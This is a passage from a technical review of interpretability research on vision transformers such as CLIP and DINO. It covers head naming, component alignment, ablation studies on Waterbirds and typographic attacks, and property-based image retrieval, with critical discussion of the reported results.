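The first term is the average cosine distance between the sum and CLIP's vector. The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes a map more the further it is from orthogonal. An orthogonal map only rotates or reflects vectors. Training needs images but no labels, and Balasubramanian and colleagues used at most one pass through ImageNet's validation images.

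Without the penalty, training could map a single head to CLIP's whole vector and every other component to zero, if that head's contributions held enough information to predict the vector. The sum would fit well, but the names would mostly describe CLIP rather than the heads.

Balasubramanian and colleagues derive the penalty from two conditions on lengths. If a vector u is no longer than a vector v, then f_i(u) should be no longer than f_i(v), and also no longer than f_j(v) for any other component j. They want a head whose output varies more with shape than with texture to still do so after the mapping. For example, suppose a head's contribution is (3, 1), with shape first and texture second. A rotation can change the two directions, but it keeps the 3-to-1 ratio between them. A map that stretches texture fivefold gives (3, 5), which would make the head look like a texture head.

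They prove that the two conditions together force every map to be an orthogonal map times one shared constant, so that f_iᵀf_i = kI with the same k for all i. The proof has three steps:

1. If u and v have equal length, the first condition applies in both directions, so f_i(u) and f_i(v) have equal length too. All vectors of length 1 therefore end up with some common length c_i, and since the map is linear, it multiplies every length by c_i.
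2. Applying the second condition to the same vector under two maps, in both directions, gives c_i = c_j. All the maps share one constant c.
3. Lengths determine inner products, because u·v = ¼(‖u+v‖² − ‖u−v‖²). A map that multiplies all lengths by c thus multiplies all inner products by c², which means that f_iᵀf_i = c²I.

The penalty sets the constant to 1, which loses no generality because cosine distance ignores the length of the sum. But the penalty only pushes the maps towards orthogonality. When CLIP space has fewer dimensions than the model's output, no map can be exactly orthogonal in this sense, because every map must send some nonzero vectors to zero.

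The theorem also covers only how strong the directions are relative to each other. Whether DeiT's direction for shape maps onto CLIP's depends on the first term of the loss, which is computed only from the sum over all components.

### How well the mapped names match

Balasubramanian and colleagues could test the names on DeiT because its training with labels gave it one vector per ImageNet class in its own output space. They first ran TextSpan on DeiT's original contributions, with these class vectors as the pool, to get ten reference names per component. They then mapped the contributions to CLIP space, ran TextSpan again with CLIP's text vectors for the same class names, and counted exact matches.

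| Method | Match rate | Cosine distance to CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| One map for all components | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Separate maps, no penalty | 0.155 | 0.18 |
| Separate maps with penalty (CompAlign) | 0.185 | 0.17 |

A rate of 0.185 means that fewer than two names in ten agree. CompAlign is far better than chance, since two random lists of ten from 1,000 classes would have an average rate of 0.01, but its rate is still low for anyone who wants to read a component's role off the list. Most of the gain over the single map comes from having separate maps. The penalty adds 0.03, or about one more correct name for every three components, and the paper gives no error bars for this gain.

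Exact matching is too strict in some respects. For one component, the reference list was almost all indoor furnishings, such as a wardrobe, a desk and a bathtub. CompAlign's list had three exact matches (bathtub, dining table and shoji screen) and a filing cabinet, which fits the theme but counts as a miss. TextSpan also chooses greedily, so a different first pick changes everything after it, and two lists can differ while covering nearly the same space. But the same CompAlign list also contained a snorkel, a red wolf, a Norwich terrier and a gyromitra (a mushroom), which are too far from the theme to be near misses.

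This test uses only the names of object classes, so it doesn't test whether CompAlign preserves properties such as colour or pattern, which a property search needs. DINO and DINOv2 learn without labels, so they have no such class vectors to compare with.

For their applications, Balasubramanian and colleagues replace these lists with component scores computed from the mapped contributions. In Swin and MaxViT, for instance, single components don't respond strongly to any property, but several together can encode one well.

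### How many heads earn a name

A few well-chosen examples don't show how common clear roles are. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) ran TextSpan on the last four layers of six CLIP models, three from OpenAI and three from OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart. They named five heads by hand and gave these to ChatGPT as examples for naming the rest. Their entanglement score measures how often heads share a name, and is zero when no two heads do. Their association score is the share of heads for which a person judged that at least three texts fit the name.

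| Model (size/patch width) | Entanglement | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Base/32, OpenAI | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| Base/32, OpenCLIP | 0.52 | 0.145 |
| Base/16, OpenAI | 0.5 | 0.354 |
| Base/16, OpenCLIP | 0.541 | 0.166 |
| Large/14, OpenAI | 0.359 | 0.453 |
| Large/14, OpenCLIP | 0.343 | 0.562 |

Madasu and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to interpret. The entanglement scores support this, but the association scores clearly support it only for OpenCLIP, where they rise from about 15% to 56%. OpenAI's Large model scores only slightly higher on association than its Base model with 32-pixel patches.

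The best score, 0.562, means that 36 of 64 heads have at least three texts that fit their name. In the weakest model, only 7 of 48 heads do. Gandelsman and colleagues worked with a Large OpenCLIP model, so their examples come from the kind of model where naming works best.

Both scores depend on ChatGPT's choice of words. If it calls one head "colors" and another "black and white", the two count as separate. Broader names would raise the entanglement score. ChatGPT also names a head even when its texts don't support a name. In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) describe a head named "Professions" whose texts include Italian pizzerias, a motorsport race and urban street fashion. Their Concept Consistency Score counts how many of a head's five texts fit its name, so such heads score low.

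### Names from the weights alone

TextSpan can find only what varies across the images it is given. If few of them contain writing, the output of a head that detects letters will vary little with letters, and TextSpan may give the head other names. Gentile and colleagues avoid this problem by examining the head's value-output matrix, which is the same for every image. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into 64 pairs of directions. In each pair, the head reads one direction from a token and writes the other in response, and a singular value gives the strength of the connection.

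They map each written direction into CLIP space and describe it as a weighted sum of a few concepts, with no negative weights. The concepts come from ConceptNet, a public database with 1.35 million entries. The simplest approach would take the nearest concepts, but a direction for "red apple" might then get only "apple". Their algorithm, COMP, adds concepts one by one, and each time chooses the concept γ with the highest

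$$\mathrm{score}(\gamma) = \langle r, \gamma\rangle + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S}\langle \gamma, \gamma_j\rangle$$

where r is the part of the direction still unexplained and S is the set of concepts chosen so far. The first term favours concepts that explain the remainder, and the second favours concepts similar to those already on the list.

Individual directions within a head get their own texts, which is finer than naming the whole head. The strongest direction of head 8 in layer 23 gets "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and the head's other leading directions also concern colours. Many heads get the same role as in TextSpan. For head 4 of layer 20, TextSpan gives texts about pairs, trios and groups of people, and the strongest direction here gets "two girls", "two combatants" and "comedy duos". Head 7 of layer 22 has texts about the seasons in TextSpan and winter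 concepts here. Since TextSpan uses images and this method uses weights, the agreement makes it less likely that the names are artifacts of ImageNet. But both methods rely on CLIP's text encoder, so they would share any errors from it.

The most useful difference between the two methods is in head 11 of layer 23. TextSpan's first two descriptions for this head were letters, but the next two were a fin and an unusual angle. In the weights, the head's leading directions correspond to letters such as C, M and S. The pool of descriptions had plenty of letters, so TextSpan may have missed the theme because the images contained too little writing. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) notes that Basile and colleagues also found letter-reading heads in late layers, but says the roles of single heads are still underexplored.

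Gentile and colleagues tested how well their concepts reconstruct a direction and how coherent the lists are. A language model rated coherence from 1 to 5. Taking the nearest concepts gave coherent lists but poor reconstructions. Without the similarity term, the reconstructions were good but the lists were disjointed. COMP fell between the two. When they replaced the last layer's directions with the reconstructions, zero-shot accuracy hardly fell.

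The coherence ratings are weak evidence that the directions have coherent meanings, because COMP rewards similar concepts and so partly creates the coherence being rated. COMP also bans negative weights, so it names only one end of each axis. Which end it names is arbitrary, because reversing both directions of a pair leaves the matrix unchanged. If a direction ran from red at one end to green at the other, the list would include only one of them.

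The method can also compare text pools directly. ConceptNet gave better reconstructions than TextSpan's 3,498 sentences, a list of 15,000 common words and phrases, and WordNet's 153,000 entries, with every algorithm and at every list length. This is partly because ConceptNet makes finer distinctions, such as separate entries for "cherry red" and "scarlet red", and partly because the two smallest pools leave out violent and sexual content. CLIP encodes such content, so those pools can't correctly name a direction for it. But a bigger pool isn't enough by itself. When Gentile and colleagues gave ConceptNet to TextSpan, TextSpan's names still matched the images less well than those from their own method.

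Gentile and colleagues call their method data-free, but it does use a collection of captioned photographs, only to compute an average image vector. They subtract this vector to correct for the fact that CLIP's image and text vectors lie in separate regions of the space. The names are less reliable in earlier layers, where both reconstruction and coherence decline. One likely reason is that CLIP's final map is meant for the output of the last layer.

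### Starting from the property

For retrieval, one usually knows the property and wants to find the matching heads. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) searches in this direction, from a known property to the heads, in models that generate text. Its dictionary is the model's unembedding matrix, which has one vector for every word or word fragment the model can produce. The method can also be used like TextSpan to name heads, as it is for the language model Mistral-7B. One head gets "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February", and another gets names from politics.

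To find the heads for a property, they restrict the dictionary to keywords for that property, such as colour words, and measure what fraction of each head's variance these words explain. The heads with the highest fractions are the candidates. A head can therefore rank highly for several properties, and a property can have any number of heads.

They then tested the candidate heads by reversing the sign of their outputs. In LLaVA-NeXT, which writes captions for images, reversing 16 heads removed almost all colour words while caption quality stayed above 80% of its original level. A caption about a dachshund in a pink sweater lost only the word "pink". Multiplying the outputs by 5 produced more colour words. Intervening on random heads from the same layers had much less effect. They also found that the heads for two sets of digit images overlap considerably, and that reversing them impairs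 the recognition of traffic signs, many of which show numbers.

This is stronger evidence for a head's role than a coherent list of texts, because the intervention changes the predicted property and mostly leaves the rest unchanged. However, the heads are in the language part of LLaVA-NeXT, not in a vision encoder such as CLIP's. The choice of heads also depends on the keywords, and Basile and colleagues warn that an incomplete or noisy list can bias it. Reversing a head also changes the input to all later layers, so the results combine its direct and indirect effects.

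## Ablation experiments on named components

A coherent list of texts suggests what a head does, but the model may not depend on that head. Researchers check this by mean ablation, which replaces a component's contribution with its average over a dataset. For example, if a head adds 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 to the "striped pattern" scores of three images, after mean ablation it adds 0.3 to each and no longer helps to tell them apart. Mean ablation measures only the effect of what varies between images, so it would change nothing if the head had added 0.5 to every image, whereas setting the head's contribution to zero would lower all three scores.

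The value that replaces an ablated component's output can affect the result. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared several replacements in language models and vision transformers. The least damaging replacement varied with the model and setting, but values taken from other inputs usually did the most damage. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) found the same results whether the removed CLIP heads were replaced with zeros or averages.

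Where the replacement happens matters more. The two founding papers change only the terms of the final sum, so they measure direct effects. Other experiments disable a head while the model is running, so the outputs of later layers can change in response.

### Which layers carry the direct effect

Gandelsman and colleagues first replaced the direct contributions of all the MLPs in three CLIP models at once. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.2% to 67.0% in the Base model, from 75.3% to 74.1% in the Large model and from 78.0% to 76.3% in the Huge model. They then replaced the attention layers cumulatively, starting with the first. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, where it fell sharply.

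This is why they named only the heads in those four layers. It does not follow that CLIP could work without its MLPs or early layers, because the late heads use the outputs of those components.

Balasubramanian and colleagues ablated layers in the opposite direction, from last to first, in six models. Accuracy soon dropped to zero in CLIP and DINOv2, but in DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT, which were trained on ImageNet, it declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half of the layers were ablated. MaxViT lost very little accuracy when its last four layers were ablated.

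They conclude that the ImageNet-trained models store useful information redundantly across layers. That seems right. The ablation changes only the final sum, so later layers can't compensate, and the remaining contributions must already have held enough information to classify the images. Labels can't be the cause of the redundancy, because DINO was trained without them. But CLIP and DINOv2 were also trained on far more images and with different objectives, so six models aren't enough to show which difference matters. In a redundant model, removing one component may reduce accuracy only slightly, even if that component encodes a property well.

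### Location heads and the Waterbirds test

Waterbirds is a dataset built to expose reliance on backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues cut waterbirds and landbirds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land. A model that relies on the background does badly on two of the four resulting groups, landbirds over water and waterbirds over land. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. CLIP can be expected to do badly here, since *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) found that background patches match the text better than the bird does in all four groups.

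If some heads encode location, removing them should make CLIP rely less on the background. Gandelsman and colleagues searched their TextSpan lists by hand for heads that represent geographic places or kinds of scene, and mean-ablated the direct contributions of all these heads. As a control, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result.

| CLIP model | Worst group, full model | Best of five random removals | Location heads removed |
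|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| Large | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| Huge | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

In the Large model, removing one control set of random heads raised worst-group accuracy by 10 points, so a gain alone is weak evidence of what the removed heads do. Removing the location heads raised it by 25.2 points, 15.2 more than removing the best random set. This finding is stronger because the comparison uses the best of five random results. In the other two models, the location heads' lead is only 5 to 6 points.

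The Huge model's gain is small partly because the measure counts only the worst group, which was waterbirds on land, at 37.2%. The model also classified only 69.8% of waterbirds on water correctly, so it seems biased towards "landbird" whatever the background, and removing location heads can't correct that. Removing them did raise accuracy on landbirds on water from 71.0% to 87.9%.

The difference in accuracy between a bird's two backgrounds is a better measure of reliance on the background. In the Huge model, the ablation reduced this gap from 32.6 to 19.0 points for waterbirds and from 25.4 to 10.1 for landbirds. In the Large model, it reduced the gap from 26.9 to 14.3 for waterbirds and from 47.1 to 22.0 for landbirds. By this measure, the ablation worked about as well in both models.

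Balasubramanian and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models in 2024. They rebuilt the dataset without background pictures that already contained birds. They used component scores, instead of picking heads by hand, to find ten components per model associated with location but not with birds, and replaced those components with their averages over Waterbirds. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after.

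| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 98.5 → 97.1 | 73.3 → 81.5 | 78.7 → 88.6 | 99.1 → 98.0 |
| CLIP | 92.0 → 81.4 | 50.7 → 74.6 | 53.4 → 74.4 | 94.8 → 85.7 |
| DINO | 98.5 → 94.4 | 80.0 → 91.1 | 83.2 → 94.3 | 98.2 → 95.6 |
| DINOv2 | 99.4 → 98.9 | 96.7 → 98.1 | 97.1 → 97.8 | 100.0 → 99.7 |
| Swin | 98.9 → 98.9 | 83.4 → 87.1 | 89.3 → 92.3 | 99.4 → 99.4 |
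| MaxViT | 95.9 → 94.2 | 79.6 → 81.4 | 77.7 → 83.2 | 97.0 → 96.1 |

Accuracy rose in both mismatched groups for every model. In most models, the matched groups, where the background had helped, lost some accuracy. CLIP lost about 10 points in each, which matters when most birds appear in their usual surroundings. If 95% of the photographs had the matching background and both kinds of bird were equally common, CLIP's overall accuracy would fall from about 91% to 83%, even though its worst-group accuracy rose from 50.7% to 74.4%.

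The paper reports no random removals, a serious gap given how much they helped in the earlier experiment. The results across groups still fit the claim that the components carry information about the background, since accuracy rose where the background misled the model and mostly fell where it helped.

Later work has varied the method. *Debiasing CLIP* looks for heads that work against the correct answer in the worst groups, mean-ablates them, and then strengthens the class information in other heads. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) instead splits the final image vector of a Base model into 50 concepts and removes those related to the background, which raised worst-group accuracy by 22.6%. The figures are hard to compare because the models differ, but the second result shows that reliance on the background can be reduced without editing heads. Success on Waterbirds is therefore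 evidence that the chosen heads carry location, but it doesn't establish that heads are the best unit for isolating it.

### Do heads with consistent names matter more?

In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu and colleagues asked whether heads with coherent names matter more to the model than other heads. They gave each head a Concept Consistency Score, which counts how many of its five TextSpan texts fit the name ChatGPT gave the head. A text counts only if three other language models all agree that it fits. One of the researchers also judged 100 texts for each of three models and agreed closely with the language models (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81 to 0.83).

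They then disabled either all heads scoring 5 or all heads scoring 0 or 1, by setting their attention weights to zero in the running model. The table shows the change in zero-shot accuracy, in percentage points, on CIFAR-10 (ten classes of everyday objects and animals) and Food-101 (dishes).

| Model (size/patch width) | High / low heads | CIFAR-10, high removed | CIFAR-10, low removed | Food-101, high removed | Food-101, low removed |
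|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base/32, OpenAI | 8 / 4 | −4.4 | −2.1 | −10.6 | −1.9 |
| Base/32, OpenCLIP | 11 / 8 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −3.5 | −0.9 |
| Base/16, OpenAI | 10 / 4 | −14.2 | −1.7 | −12.4 | −1.4 |
| Base/16, OpenCLIP | 13 / 6 | −3.9 | −7.4 | −19.1 | −5.2 |
| Large/14, OpenAI | 16 / 11 | −0.7 | −1.0 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| Large/14, OpenCLIP | 21 / 3 | −1.8 | −0.1 | −4.6 | −0.7 |

Madasu and colleagues say that removing high-scoring heads consistently does more damage than removing low-scoring ones. The Food-101 results support this in all six models, but the CIFAR-10 results don't. In the Base/16 OpenCLIP model, removing 6 low-scoring heads did almost twice as much damage on CIFAR-10 as removing 13 high-scoring ones. On a dataset of pet breeds, both Large models improved after either removal, in some cases only slightly. The comparison is also uneven because every model has more high-scoring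 heads than low-scoring ones.

They also removed as many random heads as high-scoring ones, with five draws per model, and this did only minor damage. This comparison is fairer, but it doesn't match the heads by layer. In the Base/16 OpenAI model, which is damaged most on CIFAR-10, six of the ten high-scoring heads are in the last layer, which holds only a quarter of the heads considered. In OpenAI's Large model, which is hardly damaged, three of the sixteen high-scoring heads are in the last layer. Position in the network might therefore explain part of the damage from removing high-scoring heads.

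Matching heads to tasks gives better evidence of their roles. In a Base/16 model, disabling the high-scoring location heads cut accuracy at recognising the country where a photograph was taken from 22.8% to 14.1%. Disabling heads for unrelated concepts had little effect, so a general loss of quality does not explain the drop.

They also report that high-scoring heads contribute to social bias. They ranked photographs of people by how well they matched 104 occupations and measured how over-represented the most favoured group was at the top. On the FairFace dataset, disabling the high-scoring heads lowered this skew in 11 of 12 comparisons. Race skew in the Base/16 OpenAI model fell from 64.6 to 55.6, but several other reductions were below one point. On a second dataset, gender skew fell from 4.05 to 1.22 in one model and rose from 0.81 to 2.03 in another.

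The bias tables don't include a comparison with removing random heads. A damaged model ranks people more haphazardly, which could reduce skew by itself, so these results don't establish that the high-scoring heads are the main source of the skew.

### Heads that read text

CLIP learns to read words in images as well as to recognise objects, and the two can conflict. In a typographic attack, CLIP may classify a photograph of a cat as a goose because the word "Goose" is written over it. *Dyslexify* (2025) traced the problem to attention heads and set the outputs of a selected group of these heads to zero at the class token. Its search for the heads requires labelled images.

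*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* finds such heads without class labels. It trains a sparse dictionary that splits each late head's output into learned features, and scores the heads in two ways. The Clarity Score is the average similarity between the images that activate a feature. It is low for text features because a shop sign and a book cover have little in common apart from the writing. The Text Attribution Score adds a strip of text to an image and measures how much of a feature's activation comes from that strip. In the selected heads, the method moves all the class token's attention from the patches to the class token itself, so these heads no longer pass it information from the patches.

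The researchers tested five CLIP models on three existing benchmarks and a synthetic one. These are the average accuracies at naming the object, in per cent:

| Method | No added text | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
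| Text Attribution Score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |

The largest gain was 46.9 points, for the Huge model on Disentangling, a set of only 171 images. The largest drop on ordinary images was 3.3 points, in the biggest model. Suppressing a head only when its output is unusually large reduced this drop to 0.4 points and kept most of the gains.

This study has the most informative random control of those discussed here. For each model, the researchers drew 20 random sets from the same late layers, each with as many heads as the Clarity Score selected. On the synthetic benchmark, the average effect of a random set ranged from −5.1 to +7.9 points across models, while the selected heads gained 12.8 to 23.3. The selected heads beat the best random set in every model, though by only 0.2 points in the largest. Some random sets gained more than 16 points and others lost more than 45, so a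 single random draw would be a poor control.

The name "text-reading" slightly overstates what these heads do. In the Base model, scrambled letters produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words (rank correlation 0.98), so the heads seem to respond to the shapes of writing rather than to its meaning. Plain or blank borders in that model also gave a ranking that partly predicted which heads mattered, which suggests that some of them attend to borders in general. The researchers didn't measure how much suppressing these heads harms the model's ability to read text when a user wants it read.

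The method transfers unevenly to the vision encoders of chat models. It gave modest gains in Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL and none in InternVL3.5.

### Self-repair

Self-repair, in which later layers compensate for an ablated component, can make an important component look unnecessary. In 2024, Gandelsman and colleagues ablated one layer of CLIP neurons in two ways. Accuracy was 52.3% when later layers could react to the ablation and 29.6% when they could not.

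Researchers can also miss a component's role when they remove it alone, because a component that matters for only a few images, such as those with snow, may barely affect accuracy on a broad dataset. In the same paper, each neuron's second-order effect was significant for less than 2% of images. Replacing these effects with their average on all the other images hardly changed accuracy, while doing so only on the 100 images where each neuron's effect was largest clearly reduced it.

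Something like self-repair can even happen inside one attention head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) gives an example with three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0 and whose attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the output is 1. Blocking the first token shifts all the weight to the second, because the weights must still sum to 1, and the output stays at 1. Blocking only the second also leaves the output at 1. Blocking both changes it to 0, so testing one token at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

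*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) examined compensation in a hybrid vision model. The control disturbed the model at the same place and by the same amount as an ablation, but in a way unrelated to what the block had computed. Compensation depended on what the block had computed rather than on the size of the disturbance, so rescaling by layer normalisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation in that model.

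Ablating a component's contribution only in the final sum prevents later layers from compensating for its loss (self-repair), but does not remove the effect of redundancy. If two heads write the same colour information, removing one may change little.

### From removing a component to searching with it

An ablation removes the chosen components from the model, while a property search uses only those components. A head can therefore matter in one setting and be of little use in the other. Suppose a head's output varies a little with pattern and a lot with the kind of animal. Removing it could hurt a task that depends on patterns, but a search with this head alone would mostly return similar animals. If two colour heads are redundant, either might work well for a colour search, even though one can be removed without hurting the model's performance.

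Removing heads can improve results on Waterbirds even if those heads only distinguish land from water. A location search must also separate a beach from a marsh and a forest from a city, and it should ignore any bird in the picture, but none of the Waterbirds results test these abilities.

Some ablation studies measure retrieval using the whole image representation minus a few heads. Madasu and colleagues found that disabling high-scoring heads harmed text-to-video retrieval more than disabling low-scoring or random heads. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed each of the 144 heads of a Base-size CLIP model in turn, and some removals improved retrieval, by up to 1.2% in mean recall (the share of correct matches found). Removing all the harmful heads together improved it further. A head that lowers recall in a general search may still represent colour or pattern well.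 Testing this requires ranking images using that head's contribution alone.

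## Retrieving images with selected components

Searching for images by one property requires a similarity measure that depends almost entirely on that property. In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues built such a measure from a single attention head of CLIP. A year later, Balasubramanian and colleagues instead used a group of components, which they selected by a numerical score.

### Searching with one head

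The simplest search compares images using only one head's contribution to their representations. Gandelsman and colleagues ranked images by the inner product between a head's contribution to each image and the same head's contribution to a base image. For one base image, a colour head returned images of black-and-white objects, while a counting head returned images with two objects. The method needs no training, and once the heads' outputs for a collection are stored, switching from colour to counting only requires comparing a different set of vectors.

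An inner product grows with the length of the vectors, so it can favour images where the head's contribution is large. Suppose a head contributes (1, 0) to the base image, (1, 0) to a second image and (3, 3) to a third. The inner products with the base image are 1 for the second image and 3 for the third, so the third ranks higher even though the head's contribution to the second is identical to its contribution to the base image. Cosine similarity gives 1 and 0.71, so it ranks the second image higher.

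Madasu and colleagues combined all the heads that ChatGPT had given the same name and compared images by cosine similarity. For an image of a tiger, the "colors" heads of a Base-size model returned four ImageNet pictures with the same orange, black and green. Their tool can also search with single heads. For a photograph of the Taj Mahal, a "style" head returned buildings in a similar architectural style, and another head returned structures set against open skies.

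Combining heads makes sense because several heads often carry the same property, but selecting them by name means each head is either fully included or left out. The tiger example also comes from the model whose heads matched their names least often.

### The component score

Balasubramanian and colleagues instead give a number to every pairing of component and property. To score a component for pattern, they proceed as follows:

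1. They encode the pattern texts ("spotted pattern", "striped pattern" and so on) with CLIP's text encoder and turn the vectors into orthogonal directions.
2. For each image in ImageNet's validation set, they map the component's contribution into CLIP space with CompAlign and take its inner product with each direction.
3. They do the same with the sum of all the mapped contributions, which stands for the whole image representation.
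4. For each direction, they compute the correlation over images between the component's numbers and the whole representation's numbers. The component score is the average of these correlations.

In symbols, for component i and a property p with directions b₁ to b_m,

$$s_{i,p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathrm{corr}_I\left(b_j\cdot f_i(c_i),\;\; b_j\cdot \sum_r f_r(c_r)\right)$$

where c_i is the contribution, f_i is its map into CLIP space, and the correlation runs over the images I.

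Suppose there is one pattern direction, and the whole representation gives 4, 0, 3 and 1 for four images. A component that gives 2, 0, 2 and 0 for the same images has a correlation of 0.95, because it rises and falls with the whole. A component that gives 1, 1, 0 and 0 has a correlation of 0.

The score compares components with the model's own representation and doesn't use labels. If a model represents pattern badly, a component that tracks real patterns better than the rest of the model could get a low score.

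The score also combines a component's size with how closely it varies with the other components, since each component is part of the sum it is compared with. If a component varies independently of the others and supplies a quarter of the sum's variance along some direction, its correlation there is 0.5 because of its size alone. A component that adds very little can score just as highly if it rises and falls with larger ones. When the search later adds the chosen contributions, the larger ones have more influence on the result, whatever their scores.

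### Text queries

For the query "beach", Balasubramanian and colleagues take the k components with the highest scores for location and add their mapped contributions. They then rank the images by the cosine similarity between each image's sum and CLIP's vector for "beach".

To show how the results depend on the score, they ordered DeiT's components by their score for location and grouped them in threes. They then used each group to search ImageNet's validation images for "forest" and "beach", and the gallery shows the top three images per group. High-scoring groups returned suitable scenes, and the results became less relevant as the scores fell. Many groups worked, which fits the earlier finding that ImageNet-trained models hold the same information in many places.

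"Forest" is the more informative of the two queries because ImageNet has no class for forests. It does have classes for seashores and sandbars, so DeiT learned to recognise beaches from the labels.

The gallery is better evidence of where DeiT holds information about location than of how to search for beaches. It doesn't include baseline searches using the whole CLIP vector or the sum of all of DeiT's mapped contributions.

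### Example images and the score gap

Searching with a text vector filters the information in the selected components. If a location component also encodes the kind of animal, a search for "beach" will mostly ignore the animal. But a search with an example image compares everything the selected components encode about the two images. If they encode both pattern and shape, a striped towel would match other towels as readily as other striped objects.

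For example images, Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore look for components that score higher for the wanted property than for any other. They compute the difference between the score for the wanted property p and the score for each other property p′, and keep the smallest difference:

$$g_{i,p} = \min_{p'\neq p}\left(s_{i,p}-s_{i,p'}\right)$$

They choose the components for which this score gap is largest. Here are two components and a search for pattern:

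| | Pattern | Shape | Colour | Score gap for pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 |
| Component B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 |

Component A has the higher score for pattern, but its score for shape is nearly as high. The rule picks component B.

The search then adds the original contributions of the components chosen using CLIP, without mapping them into CLIP space. It ranks images by the cosine similarity of these sums.

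The rule favours selective components, even those that carry little of the property. A component with scores of 0.45 for pattern and 0 for both shape and colour has a gap of 0.45, so it would rank above component B despite carrying pattern less strongly. The gap also doesn't have to be positive. If every component scored higher for animals than for patterns, the rule would still return the components with the least negative gaps.

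The choice of component also depends on which properties are on the list. Suppose someone adds fabric, and component A scores 0.2 for it while component B scores 0.55. B's gap falls to 0.05 and A's stays at 0.1, so the search now uses A. The lists used by Balasubramanian and colleagues overlap in places, with zebra and cheetah among the animals and striped and spotted among the patterns. A component that recognises zebras by their stripes may have similar scores for "zebra" and "striped", and so a small gap for either.

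Properties that are not on the list cause a different problem, because the scores cover only a few directions in the component's output, while the search compares the whole output. Suppose a component encodes pattern in its first coordinate and scene lighting, which is not on the list, in its second. The query is a striped object in bright light, at (1, 3). Its cosine similarity is −0.8 with a striped object in dim light, at (1, −3), and 0.8 with a plain object in bright light, at (−1, 3). The search therefore returns the plain object, even if the component's score for pattern is perfect.

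### What the example galleries show

The best-known example uses an image of a leopard-print handbag as the query. The components for pattern returned images of leopards, and the components for fabric returned other bags of similar glossy material. For a ball with a spiral pattern, one set of components returned other spirals and another returned objects of a similar shape. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the results resemble the query in the chosen property but not overall.

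The leopards seem to support this. A search with a whole-image vector would probably return mainly bags, so the chosen components must have left out much of the information that the object is a bag. It is less clear that they represent pattern in general, because ImageNet has classes for leopards, snow leopards, jaguars and cheetahs, and a component that detects big cats by their spots would return the same pictures. Retrieving a leopard-print sofa or a spotted dog would be better evidence for a pattern component.

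The fabric result is weaker because a search for handbags would also return bags. The components would have to find something other than a bag, such as a glossy jacket, to separate fabric from object.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also tuned the number of components, k, separately for each example image, which limits what the galleries can show. With too few components, the results didn't resemble the query at all, and with too many, they resembled it in every respect. The usual k was about 3, or about 9 for Swin and MaxViT. The galleries therefore show that some k gives good results for each of these images, but a working search engine would need to set k before anyone has seen the results. Measuring how often a search succeeds requires a task with known right answers, such as the one that *Prompt-Guided Attention Head Selection for Focus-Oriented Image Retrieval* (2025) set up for finding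 a specific object in complex images.

### Agreement with CLIP's own judgement

Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested the component score numerically. For each text, such as "striped pattern", they computed the cosine similarity between the text and a component's mapped contribution to every image. They did the same with CLIP's representation of each image, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of similarities. The average correlation over all the texts for a property measures how well the component can find images with that property, using CLIP's similarities as the reference.

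This gives a second ranking of the components, which they compared with the ranking by component score using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Model | Colour | Texture | Animal | Person | Location | Pattern | Shape | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 0.679 | 0.563 | 0.774 | 0.596 | 0.818 | 0.597 | 0.764 | 0.684 |
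| DINO | 0.663 | 0.657 | 0.781 | 0.742 | 0.833 | 0.680 | 0.706 | 0.723 |
| DINOv2 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 0.875 | 0.714 | 0.857 | 0.597 | 0.510 | 0.703 |
| Swin | 0.795 | 0.720 | 0.904 | 0.780 | 0.912 | 0.760 | 0.739 | 0.801 |
| MaxViT | 0.872 | 0.832 | 0.911 | 0.828 | 0.901 | 0.803 | 0.797 | 0.849 |

The averages range from 0.684 for DeiT to 0.849 for MaxViT. Individual results range from 0.510 (shape in DINOv2) to 0.912 (location in Swin). Location and animals have the highest correlations across the five models, and texture and pattern have the lowest. The paper gives no error bars.

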